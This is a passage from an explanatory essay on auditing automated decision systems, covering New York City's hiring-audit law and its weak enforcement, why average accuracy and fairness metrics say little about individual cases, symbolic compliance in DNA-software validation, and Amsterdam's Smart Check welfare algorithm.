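For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners to study the law from the auditors' side. They concluded that it had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Because the law left such basic terms unclear, auditors, vendors and employers worked out its meaning among themselves, in ways that failed to protect applicants. The researchers also found that industry lobbying had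 helped narrow the definition of a covered tool. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common each difficulty was, but they help explain why the students found so little.

### The Comptroller's review

DCWP could have investigated the employers whose websites had no audit posted. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called that enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and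 publication.

The department had chosen the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so its review could not find employers that had ignored the law. The 17 violations are only potential, since nobody has fully investigated them, but the gap between one and 17 suggests that the department's checks were superficial. The department had not followed its own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

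DCWP relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP received two complaints during the review period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. In its guidance, DCWP tells people to include the name and type of the tool in their complaint. A candidate whose employer never gave notice would probably not know that a tool was used, let alone its name, so the employers that concealed the most were the least likely to attract a complaint.

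DCWP's commissioner at the time had told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first". DCWP replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, technical advice, and closer checks of the annual audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding violations without complaints, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

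### New enforcers in 2026

Some of this may have changed under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to lead consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a department with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Greater capacity could solve part of the null-compliance problem, because the commissioner can use subpoenas to find out which tools an employer uses and how heavily it relies on them.

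In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an office of AI oversight within DCWP. Harmalkar's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* attributes the bill to the Comptroller's review. The office would handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI and recommend enforcement, according to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). A separate measure, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. Neither measure would set a passing score for private employers.

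### What the law achieved

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that some jurisdiction had to try such a law first. It obliges employers to publish audit figures in a common form, whereas HireVue could keep its audit report confidential. At least 116 audits were public by early November 2024. Without them, the students and the Comptroller would have had little to examine, and the law's faults would have been harder to demonstrate.

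The law also gave auditors practice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) drew on audits under the law to offer other cities and states lessons about data, the choice of groups and the limits of impact ratios. They work for Eticas, which built software to help employers comply, so they benefit if such laws spread. Still, other lawmakers can easily learn from New York's mistakes. That is a weaker reason for New York to leave the law as it is, because the harm from those mistakes falls on job applicants.

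The law did more to establish the actor and the account than the other three conditions of accountability. It makes the employer responsible for the audit, so the hotel can't pass that duty to its vendor, and it requires the account to be public. But both depend on the employer accepting that the law applies. The standard specifies how to calculate the ratios but sets no limit on how unequal they may be. DCWP had the power to act as a forum, but in the first two years it lacked the expertise and seldom looked beyond the documents that employers chose to publish.

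The law imposes fines for missing audits and notices. The hotel owes nothing under this law if it publishes a ratio of 0.33, but it can be fined for each day it fails to publish a ratio of 1.00. A similar law for public benefits would make the benefits office publish how often its fraud score flagged people of each sex and race. These figures would not reveal the problem with irregular earnings, which are not a required category, and the office could keep using the score.

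Local Law 144 leaves redress to other laws. A woman rejected by the hotel's tool might learn from the hotel's website that women were three quarters as likely as men to get an interview. She would not learn her own score, and she would have no right under this law to have her application reconsidered.

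## Why good average performance does not settle an individual case

A rejected candidate could not tell from an impact ratio of 1.00 or a low error rate whether the hiring tool had assessed her correctly. Part of the reason is arithmetic, since both figures are calculated across many candidates.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose the benefits office scores 10,000 applications, of which 500 have a real problem. The score catches 80% of the problems and wrongly flags 10% of the honest applicants. (These invented figures are rounder than those in the developer's model card, to make the sums easier.)

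| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The score classifies 8,950 of the 10,000 applications correctly, so its accuracy is 89.5%. Flagging nobody would raise that to 95%. But only 400 of the score's 1,350 flags, about 30%, are right. The other 950 are honest applicants, who outnumber the rest by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tenth of them produces more than twice as many flags as the problems the score catches. A caseworker who hears "89.5% accurate" and assumes that a flag is 89.5% likely to be right overestimates that likelihood threefold.

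Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested it on 1,881 people released in 2019. It was 71.5% accurate but missed 84% of those who returned to prison within five years. Only 29% of the group returned, so predicting that nobody would return would have been almost as accurate, at about 71%.

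The value of a flag also depends on how common the problem is in the place that uses the score. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) discusses the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts use before trial. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool. If real problems at the benefits office were a tenth as common, the same error rates would produce 40 correct flags and 995 wrong ones, so only about 4% of flags would be right.

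Equal error rates for two groups do not make a flag equally trustworthy in both. If the 10,000 applicants were divided into two groups of 5,000, with 400 real problems in group A and 100 in group B, a flag would be more likely to be correct in group A.

| | Real problems | Problems caught | Honest applicants flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 320 (80%) | 460 of 4,600 (10%) | 320 of 780 (41%) |
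| Group B | 100 | 80 (80%) | 490 of 4,900 (10%) | 80 of 570 (14%) |

An auditor who compared error rates would find no disparity between the groups. Yet if the office suspended everyone it flagged, 59% of the people suspended in group A would be honest, compared with 86% in group B. For flags to be correct as often in group B as in group A, while still catching 80% of the problems in group B, the office would have to cut the number of honest people it flags there from 490 to 115. Honest people in group A would then be about four times as likely to be flagged as honest people in group B. Northpointe cited this conflict between definitions of fairness in defence of its tool. Wang and colleagues point out that no choice of definition removes the conflict, because each captures something that matters.

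### Equally accurate models that disagree

The flag might also depend on which model the developer happened to choose. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, say a problem has "predictive multiplicity" when several models can have nearly the same accuracy but make conflicting predictions about particular people. In their smallest example, recast here as 100 benefit claims, a claim has a real problem if the claimant has changed either address or job, but not both.

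| Changed address | Changed job | Claims | Truth | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | Honest | Clear | Clear | Clear | **Flag** |
| No | Yes | 25 | Problem | Flag | Flag | **Clear** | Flag |
| Yes | No | 25 | Problem | Flag | **Clear** | Flag | Flag |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | Honest | **Flag** | Clear | Clear | Clear |

Each model makes 25 mistakes, shown in bold, so all four are 75% accurate, but the mistakes affect different people. An honest claimant who has changed both address and job is flagged only if the developer picks Model 1.

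Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whom at least one competing model would classify differently from the model in use. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose classification could change if the office switched to a single competing model. In the example, ambiguity is 100%, because for every claim, at least one other model gives a different answer, and discrepancy is 50%, because any two models disagree about 50 claims.

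Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no question only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy can't exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the extra error allowed in a competing model. If the fraud score were the best model available, with its 10.5% error rate, and a competing model's error rate could be one percentage point higher, the limit would be 22%. Switching models could then change the result for up to 2,200 of the 10,000 applicants.

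Real data rarely reach the limit, but the numbers can still be large. Marx and colleagues built their own models from records of people scored by Northpointe's COMPAS tool. Among models within one percentage point of the best at predicting rearrest, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

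These figures describe what could happen if someone searched for a model that reversed a given person's result. Most developers would never come across many of these models. When Marx and colleagues instead varied the settings of a standard method, ambiguity in the rearrest data was only 10%.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much a person's classification depends on the sample used to train the model. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data and calculated, for each person, the chance that two of the models would agree. If 81 models flagged an applicant and 20 cleared her, that chance would be 1 − (2 × 81 × 20) / (101 × 100), or about 0.68. A result near 0.5 means that her classification is effectively a coin toss. In the COMPAS data, about half of the people scored below 0.7 and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5.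 Yet the average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so an audit of group error rates could have missed the inconsistency.

Later research has also found large effects from random choices during training, such as the order of the training examples. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that these choices can produce ambiguity of up to about 50% among models of similar accuracy. The group most affected also varies. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people in models that predict the probability of rearrest. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which group fairness constraints, which are meant to equalise results between groups, made individual predictions more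 arbitrary.

An organisation called to account for its model's decisions often cites the model's accuracy. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a "crisis of justifiability" when one model refuses a loan that another, equally accurate model would have approved. The lender can explain why it uses an accurate model, but that explanation applies equally to the model that would have approved the loan.

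The Catalan study is the best evidence that the problem can be modest. Singh and Castillo built 78 models of similar accuracy to replace RisCanvi. Two models chosen at random agreed on 91% of the people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%, even though they gave quite different weights to the same facts. They disagreed mostly about people close to the cut-off. The researchers had allowed only models in which adverse facts never lowered a person's risk and error rates were similar across groups, which may have excluded the most erratic models. A developer therefore can't assume that its predictions are either arbitrary or stable, but it can check by training more models.

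Disagreement between models also matters less if the final decision barely depends on the score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers were randomly shown one of the two scores. On average, a more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chance of admission. But these officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. At the benefits office, by contrast, a flag alone is enough to stop the applicant's payments.

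### A promise on average and a promise to one person

Even a developer that settles on one model could attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. Conformal prediction is a popular way to do this because it has a mathematical guarantee and works with any model. Suppose the office wants to estimate what each claimant will earn next month, as a range that contains the true amount 90% of the time.

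1. The office divides its past claims into two parts and trains a model on the first.
2. It uses the model to predict earnings in the second part, say 99 claims, and records the size of each error.
3. It sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is £200.
4. For each new claimant, it gives the model's prediction plus or minus £200. If the model predicts £900 for the applicant, her range is £700 to £1,100.

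If the applicant comes from the same population as the 99 past claimants, her error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99.

Statisticians call this marginal coverage, because the 90% is an average over everyone who might apply. Suppose a fifth of claimants have irregular earnings. The ranges could be right for every claimant with regular earnings and for only half of the others, and the average would still be 90%. The applicant, whose earnings are irregular, would want conditional coverage, which means the range has a 90% chance of being right for people with exactly her characteristics.

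No useful method can guarantee that for everyone without assumptions about the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, credit the basic proof to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. Any method that met the guarantee for every possible population would give ranges of infinite average width, except for people whose exact combination of characteristics is common enough to recur. The office's records may contain nobody exactly like the applicant. Unless the office assumes that people with similar records have similar earnings, her earnings could be any amount, and only a range that includes every amount would be safe.

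Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker promise, 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to keep it is to give everybody a range with 99% coverage overall. Among 10,000 claimants, about 100 ranges would be wrong. Even if all 100 belonged to one group of 1,000 people, 90% of that group would still have a correct range. But ranges with 99% coverage may be too wide to be useful, and the researchers proved that no method can do substantially better.

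Fraud scores have the same problem. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome among people with given characteristics. When the outcome is yes or no, as with fraud, that average is the probability of fraud among people with the applicant's characteristics.

A prediction about her may still be excellent, but the theorems mean that the office can't show this without defending some assumption. The usual assumption, that similar people have similar outcomes, is hardest to defend for people with unusual circumstances. The office can make more modest promises about groups it chooses in advance. For instance, it could promise 90% coverage for people with irregular earnings if it has enough past claims from them.

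### Which group the applicant belongs to

Choosing groups raises what philosophers and statisticians call the reference-class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the rate of whatever one wants to predict can differ greatly between them. The test results in the developer's model card illustrate this.

| Claimants with a flag | Number | Fraudulent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 739 | 280 | 38% |
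| Those with irregular earnings | 298 | 70 | 23% |
| Those under 25 with irregular earnings | 19 | 3 | 16% |

If the applicant is 24, all three rows describe her. The people in the narrowest group resemble her most, but there are only 19 of them, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 38%. Adding her occupation and neighbourhood would narrow the group further until it contained only her, leaving no rate to calculate. Somebody has to decide where to stop, and they can't determine from the data alone which similarities matter.

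The applicant either told the truth or didn't, and 38%, 23% and 16% are all reasonable summaries of what the office knows before it looks into her claim, rather than estimates of some unknown real probability. Her bank statements could settle whether she told the truth, which a better choice of group could not. People can forge bank statements, so they are also only probable evidence. But they would probably look different if she had lied about her earnings, whereas her age and the irregularity of her work would be the same either way.

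Predictions about the future are harder to check. No document can show today whether a prisoner will reoffend in three years, and the answer may depend on events that have not happened yet. *Trust Is Not Enough*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that many social processes are too random for anyone to predict individual cases, so more data can reduce the error rate only so far. A court can't remove this uncertainty by investigating further, but it can ask how much of a person's liberty should depend on a forecast and which mistakes it would rather make.

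### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these calculations require somebody to know which predictions were right. Often nobody does, because the decision prevents the outcome that would have tested the prediction. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other 400. Of the 600, 570 repay, so the lender's records show that 95% of its approvals were right. If 300 of the people it refused would also have repaid, it was right about only 670 of the 1,000 applicants, or 67%. But its records don't show those 300 mistakes, and the people refused can't show that they would have repaid, because they never got a loan.

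*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem and warns that testing a model on a different population from the one it will judge can be highly misleading, especially about fairness. An auditor who compared repayment among approved men and women would learn nothing about creditworthy women the lender had refused. According to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), researchers have found the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

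Lenders sometimes use "reject inference", which estimates the missing outcomes for refused applicants based on the applicants they approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes before measuring differences between groups. This is better than ignoring refused applicants, but it works only if they resemble approved applicants with similar records. The lender may have refused them for reasons that make them different.

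The benefits office, by contrast, investigates the 1,350 flagged applications and can learn that 950 of those people are honest, but it never learns about the 100 problems the score missed. It therefore can't know that the score catches 80% of problems. To find out, it could investigate a random sample of unflagged applications. A sample of 500 would contain only about six problems, so the estimate would be rough, and the office would have to investigate about 494 honest people. A short check that didn't interrupt payments would keep the burden on them small.

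Sometimes an existing practice makes the recorded outcome misleading. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. These patients did better because the hospital put them in intensive care. If the hospital had used the prediction to send them home early, it would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk.

Other outcomes arrive late. In Catalonia, results took five years, so Singh and Castillo could not fully judge predictions about people released in 2019 until 2024. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time between a decision and its known result the "blind period". In simulations with about 590,000 card transactions, Solozobov delayed the results by 30 to 180 days and altered the data to see what monitoring could detect in the meantime. Monitoring detected every simulated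 change that affected the kinds of transactions coming in. It missed changes to which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions themselves looked the same as before. A fraudster who learns to imitate honest customers produces this kind of change. An auditor who examines a system during the blind period may therefore be measuring its past performance.

### Whether people do any better

Defenders of automated decisions reply that the people who would otherwise decide are inconsistent too. Two caseworkers can disagree about the same file, and one caseworker may decide it differently on another day. Wang and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of predictive systems, accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and often biased. A fixed model at least gives the same answer to the same inputs, and an auditor can test it on thousands of cases.

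This is a good reply to anyone who demands that software be reliable for every individual, since no caseworker is. But it doesn't show that a particular system is better than the people it replaces. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a simple model with two pieces of information performed about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

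Consistency can also hide arbitrariness. Suppose 51 of 101 equally good models would flag the applicant, and the office happens to use one of those 51. That model will flag her every time she applies with the same details, and if every office in the country bought it, she would get the same result everywhere. If caseworkers decided instead, a second might see that the first was wrong, and their inconsistency would give her some chance of a different answer. But that inconsistency could also lead them to wrongly flag an honest person whom the model would have cleared.

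Most offices will combine the score with caseworkers' judgment, so the useful comparison is between caseworkers with the score and caseworkers without it. The results vary. Lee and colleagues cite a study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff reduced a racial gap to 9%, from 20% under the algorithm alone. They also cite one from Kentucky, in which judges were more likely to override a recommended default and set harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black. An office would have to run its own comparison, and could not skip it on the grounds that people are generally unreliable.

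### The comparison with medicine

Another reply is that society already relies on averages when lives are at stake. Regulators approve a medicine because patients who took it in a trial did better on average than patients who didn't. Doctors then prescribe it, though they often can't tell in advance whether it will help a particular patient. If that is acceptable, it may seem odd to object to a fraud score because nobody can guarantee that it is right about a particular claimant.

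The comparison is partly fair, because the office has to choose a procedure for all its claims and average results are the right evidence for that choice. But a drug trial measures what happens to people who receive the treatment, while an accuracy figure measures only how often predictions come true. Wang and colleagues stress that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. For example, setting higher bail for people with high risk scores can make them more likely to reoffend. An equivalent trial would introduce the fraud score in randomly chosen offices, then compare them with the other offices on how much fraud they stopped, how many honest people lost their payments, and how many fell behind on rent.

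The risks and benefits also fall on different people. In medicine, the patient who risks side effects is usually the one who hopes to get better. She can refuse the medicine or stop taking it, and her doctor watches how she responds. An honest applicant can't decline to be scored, and she gets nothing directly from a wrongful suspension, since the savings go to the taxpayer. Even in medicine, an average can be a poor guide to a particular patient. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

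The reply therefore supports using the score to choose which claims to check, if a trial shows that this does more good than harm. It gives much less support to a suspension before anyone has looked at the claim. A doctor who prescribes a drug based on its average effect stops prescribing it when tests show that a particular patient reacts badly. The applicant's bank statements serve the same purpose as those tests.

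### Letting the system decline to answer

A developer can also accept the objection and design the software to account for it. Cooper and colleagues propose that a system make no prediction about a person when its retrained models disagree too much. On a standard set of census records, one version of this method, which required agreement of at least 0.75, reduced the error rate from 17% to 8% for the people it still classified. The error rate would have been close to 40% for the people it left out, so the method withheld predictions where they were much less reliable.

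The drawback depends on how many people the method leaves without a prediction. It would leave out almost half the people in the COMPAS data, and in the census data it would leave out men much more often than women. A variant that first averaged many models left out fewer people, and more equally, but its error rate was 14%. Somebody must still decide the remaining cases, and an office that bought the software to save staff time may not have the staff. If the office treated "no prediction" as suspicious, honest people with unusual circumstances would be no better off.

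Agreement between models is also not evidence that they are right. If past investigators wrongly marked people with irregular earnings as fraudulent, 101 models trained on their decisions might all agree about the applicant and all be wrong. Comparing the models detects instability in training, but not faulty data or the wrong prediction target. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) develops consistency measures that auditors could report alongside accuracy, but auditors would need to check the labels separately.

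Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the benefit of the doubt by using the lowest risk score that any of the equally good models assigns. On the 2019 releases, this policy wrongly classified 28% of the people who did not return to prison as likely to return, compared with 43% for their ordinary models. But it missed 31% of those who did return, compared with 17%. Overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 71%, partly because most people do not return to prison, so the policy might do less well where the predicted outcome is more common.

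They defend the policy by comparing it to the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and by pointing out that prisoners rarely have the information to contest a score themselves. They accept that it sacrifices some public safety. Under an equivalent rule, the benefits office would flag a claim only if every equally good model flagged it. More fraud would get through, but the office would no longer suspend anyone just because it had picked one model instead of another. That trade-off seems reasonable when someone could lose her home because of a mistake, although a ministry losing large sums to organised fraud might disagree. Marx and colleagues also list favourable treatment as a possible response, along with reporting the disagreement and not using the model at all.

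### Who should have to prove what

Wang and colleagues doubt that such repairs are enough. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They identified seven recurring faults, including unpredictable outcomes, unrepresentative data and no real way to challenge a decision. They found at least some evidence of every fault in each of eight systems used in areas such as criminal justice, child welfare, hiring and lending. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate unless the developers and the organisations that use them can justify them.

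The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers chose the eight systems for their serious consequences and adequate documentation, so the sample can't show how common the faults are. More than half of their 56 findings rested on partial or circumstantial evidence, sometimes from a related system. Some of the faults, such as the difficulty of measuring the outcome that matters, also affect written rules and human judgement. The argument applies only loosely to the fraud score, which estimates whether a claim is dishonest now, rather than what the claimant will do later.

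Wang and colleagues' demand about the burden of proof is more convincing than their general verdict, and it does not depend on every system being bad. The benefits office chose the score and holds the data needed to test it. The applicant has neither the data nor another office to apply to. Wang and colleagues say the justification should be stronger when the consequences are severe, when the person has no alternative, and when the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. They see little harm in a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday.

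They also suggest alternatives, such as simple published rules, which may be crude but which a claimant can read and dispute. For scarce goods such as university places, they recommend considering a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard, which makes it clear that nobody can rank the candidates precisely. The benefits office could also check some claims at random. This would find less fraud per check than a good score, but it would spread the inconvenience more evenly and show how much fraud the score was missing. The office would also have less to justify if a flag led only to a request for payslips while the applicant's payments continued.

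## Following the process without establishing reliability: two cases

An office that stops people's payments because of a flag has a lot to justify, but it can most easily show that it followed the rules, by producing a completed impact assessment, an audit certificate or a record of staff training. None of these establishes that its flags are right. Some critics of auditing go further and argue that organisations become skilled at producing such evidence, and that courts, regulators and the public come to accept it in place of results.

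### Evidence of process in place of results

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power tried to explain why audits had spread through British public life with so little evidence that they worked. Auditors can rarely judge the quality of teaching or surgery directly, so they check the organisation's system for controlling quality, and the organisation learns to keep the records that such a check requires. A benefits office could satisfy an auditor by proving that it reviews its fraud score every quarter, even if the auditor never asked how many honest people had lost their payments.

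The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws banned discrimination without saying what employers had to do, so employers adopted equal-opportunity policies and internal complaint procedures. Some of these changed how managers treated people, and others were symbolic compliance, which looked like obedience to the law but had little effect. Edelman found that judges increasingly took the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether it worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them.

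Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu make a similar argument about AI in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warning that audit-washing gives the public false assurance. One of their examples is an outside assessment of Google's privacy programme, the kind the Federal Trade Commission often requires in settlements. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period Google lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, so they are easier to pass than a test against an outside standard.

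Goodman and Trehu also discuss the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned from outside experts, who published a scathing 89-page report in 2020. The company promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. It was not obliged to adopt any, and it faced no fixed consequence for the findings. "Audit-washing" fits this case less well, because the report was honest and would have worried anyone who read it.

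The objection holds in a particular case only if the organisation can meet the requirements without achieving their purpose and someone with power relies on its compliance. New York's hiring law clearly allows the first. A standard for testing DNA software in American crime laboratories seems to allow both.

### A standard for DNA software

DNA from a crime scene is often a mixture from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software helps a laboratory work out whether a suspect is one of them. An analyst enters data from the crime-scene sample and the suspect's DNA, along with an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 could mean that the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect and two strangers contributed than if three strangers did. A ratio below 1 supports excluding the suspect. STRmix,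 one of the two leading products, was in use at 91 American laboratories by March 2025, according to its makers.

Before a laboratory uses the software on real cases, it must run its own tests. These should establish which kinds of sample the software is reliable for, so that analysts don't use it on others. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which sets requirements for the tests. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treat the tests as audits and ask whether a laboratory could comply with ASB 018 without fulfilling the standard's purpose.

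The researchers analysed the five reports, totalling more than 280 pages, in the only central public repository they knew of. Two were from New York City's medical examiner and the others from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. The first author listed every action that a laboratory "shall" take under the standard, and read each requirement as generously as its wording allowed. For instance, a laboratory must perform "sufficient studies" to address the variability in its work, and the researchers accepted any test that used at least two samples and captured at least one source of variability.

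On this reading, all five reports could count as compliant. But when the researchers compared them with the aims they identified in the standard and its factsheet, they found shortfalls at every stage they examined, from choosing what to test to writing up the results.

| Aim of the standard | What its wording requires | What some laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | "Evaluating" the settings that users choose | Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors |
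| Compare results with expectations set in advance | "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Maryland found that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors, and described its performance as "expected" |
| Run enough tests to allow for variation | "Sufficient" studies | Maryland tested how much repeated runs vary on one sample; New York used eight |
| Set limits on which samples the software may analyse | Nothing explicit | No laboratory ruled out a type of sample because the software had failed on it |
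| Let outsiders check the work | Document the study and keep the records | An early New York report left out the exact ratios for people who had not contributed, though its charts showed some false matches |

The most serious gap concerns the number of contributors. In a real case nobody knows how many people's DNA is in a mixture, so the analyst has to estimate the number, and a wrong estimate can greatly change the likelihood ratio. Palm Beach and Maryland supplied the true number, so they measured how well the software performs when the analyst's estimate is correct. That condition is unrealistic. In New York's 2021 report, users underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then excluded several people whose DNA was present.

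ASB 018 permits this because it requires laboratories to address accuracy and similar measures in one requirement and to evaluate users' settings in another. A laboratory can therefore measure errors with perfect settings, change the settings in a different experiment to see whether the ratio goes up or down, and never find out how often an analyst using realistic settings would get a wrong answer.

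The laboratories also described errors in ways that made them sound acceptable. One New York report stated that false matches were "not a failure of STRmix". The other claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain wrong results, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do. After several wrong exclusions, Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution". The copyright notices on two reports suggest that the software's developer did some of the testing, in which case the estimates may not have come from the laboratory's own analysts.

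### What the defendant needs to know

Suppose the police find a mixture of five people's DNA on a gun and the analyst takes it for a mixture of four. The errors in New York were wrongful exclusions, which can hurt an innocent defendant who needs the software to show that another suspect handled the gun. If his brother handled it, the software is more likely to match him falsely, because brothers share much of their DNA. Colorado and Maryland built some mixtures from relatives' DNA to test for this problem. The other three reports mention only that the samples varied in how much genetic material the contributors shared.

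A finding of high overall accuracy would help the defendant little. He needs to know whether the laboratory had shown that the software works on samples like the one from the gun, with an analyst's estimate instead of the true number. In 2024 and 2025, federal courts in California and New York excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits that the laboratories' own tests had established. Some laboratories do set usable limits, but where a laboratory has set none, the defence has nothing to compare the sample with.

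Some of the laboratories treat weak results, such as ratios between 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive. This protects a defendant from a weak false match but not from a strong one, since a mistaken ratio of 50,000 would fall outside that range and could go before the jury.

The objection also depends on somebody relying on compliance, and at least one court has. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including those of the ASB, and counted this as one factor among others in favour of admitting the evidence. A judge with no training in genetics could easily take compliance to mean that someone had found the software reliable for the kind of sample in the case. Edelman's judges drew a similar conclusion from complaint procedures.

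The study has several limits. All five reports concern one product, STRmix, and Jin and colleagues expect that around 100 such reports exist. Only Maryland's, from 2024, claims to comply with ASB 018. Three of the others predate the standard and the fourth doesn't mention it. An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly and reject some of the reports. The researchers had to infer the standard's aims. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving STRmix. They also didn't look for wrong results in real cases.

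The study therefore can't show how often laboratories use the standard to excuse weak testing, but it does show how little the standard requires. If a laboratory could meet ASB 018 with tests it had finished years before the standard was published, the standard gave it no reason to improve.

Jin and colleagues recommend more specific requirements, but these need not set the same threshold for every laboratory. A standard could require each one to state, before testing, which samples it intends to analyse and what result would count as a failure. They also want defence lawyers to help write such standards, since laboratories prefer flexibility. That seems wise, because a defence lawyer would probably have asked early on why a test should use a number that no analyst can know.

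### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam had begun designing its own welfare algorithm, Smart Check, in 2019, and wanted to show that a city could use one fairly. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes this effort, which Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, covered with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

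Smart Check scored new applications for welfare and was meant eventually to replace the caseworkers who chose which ones to investigate. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes. More than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them.

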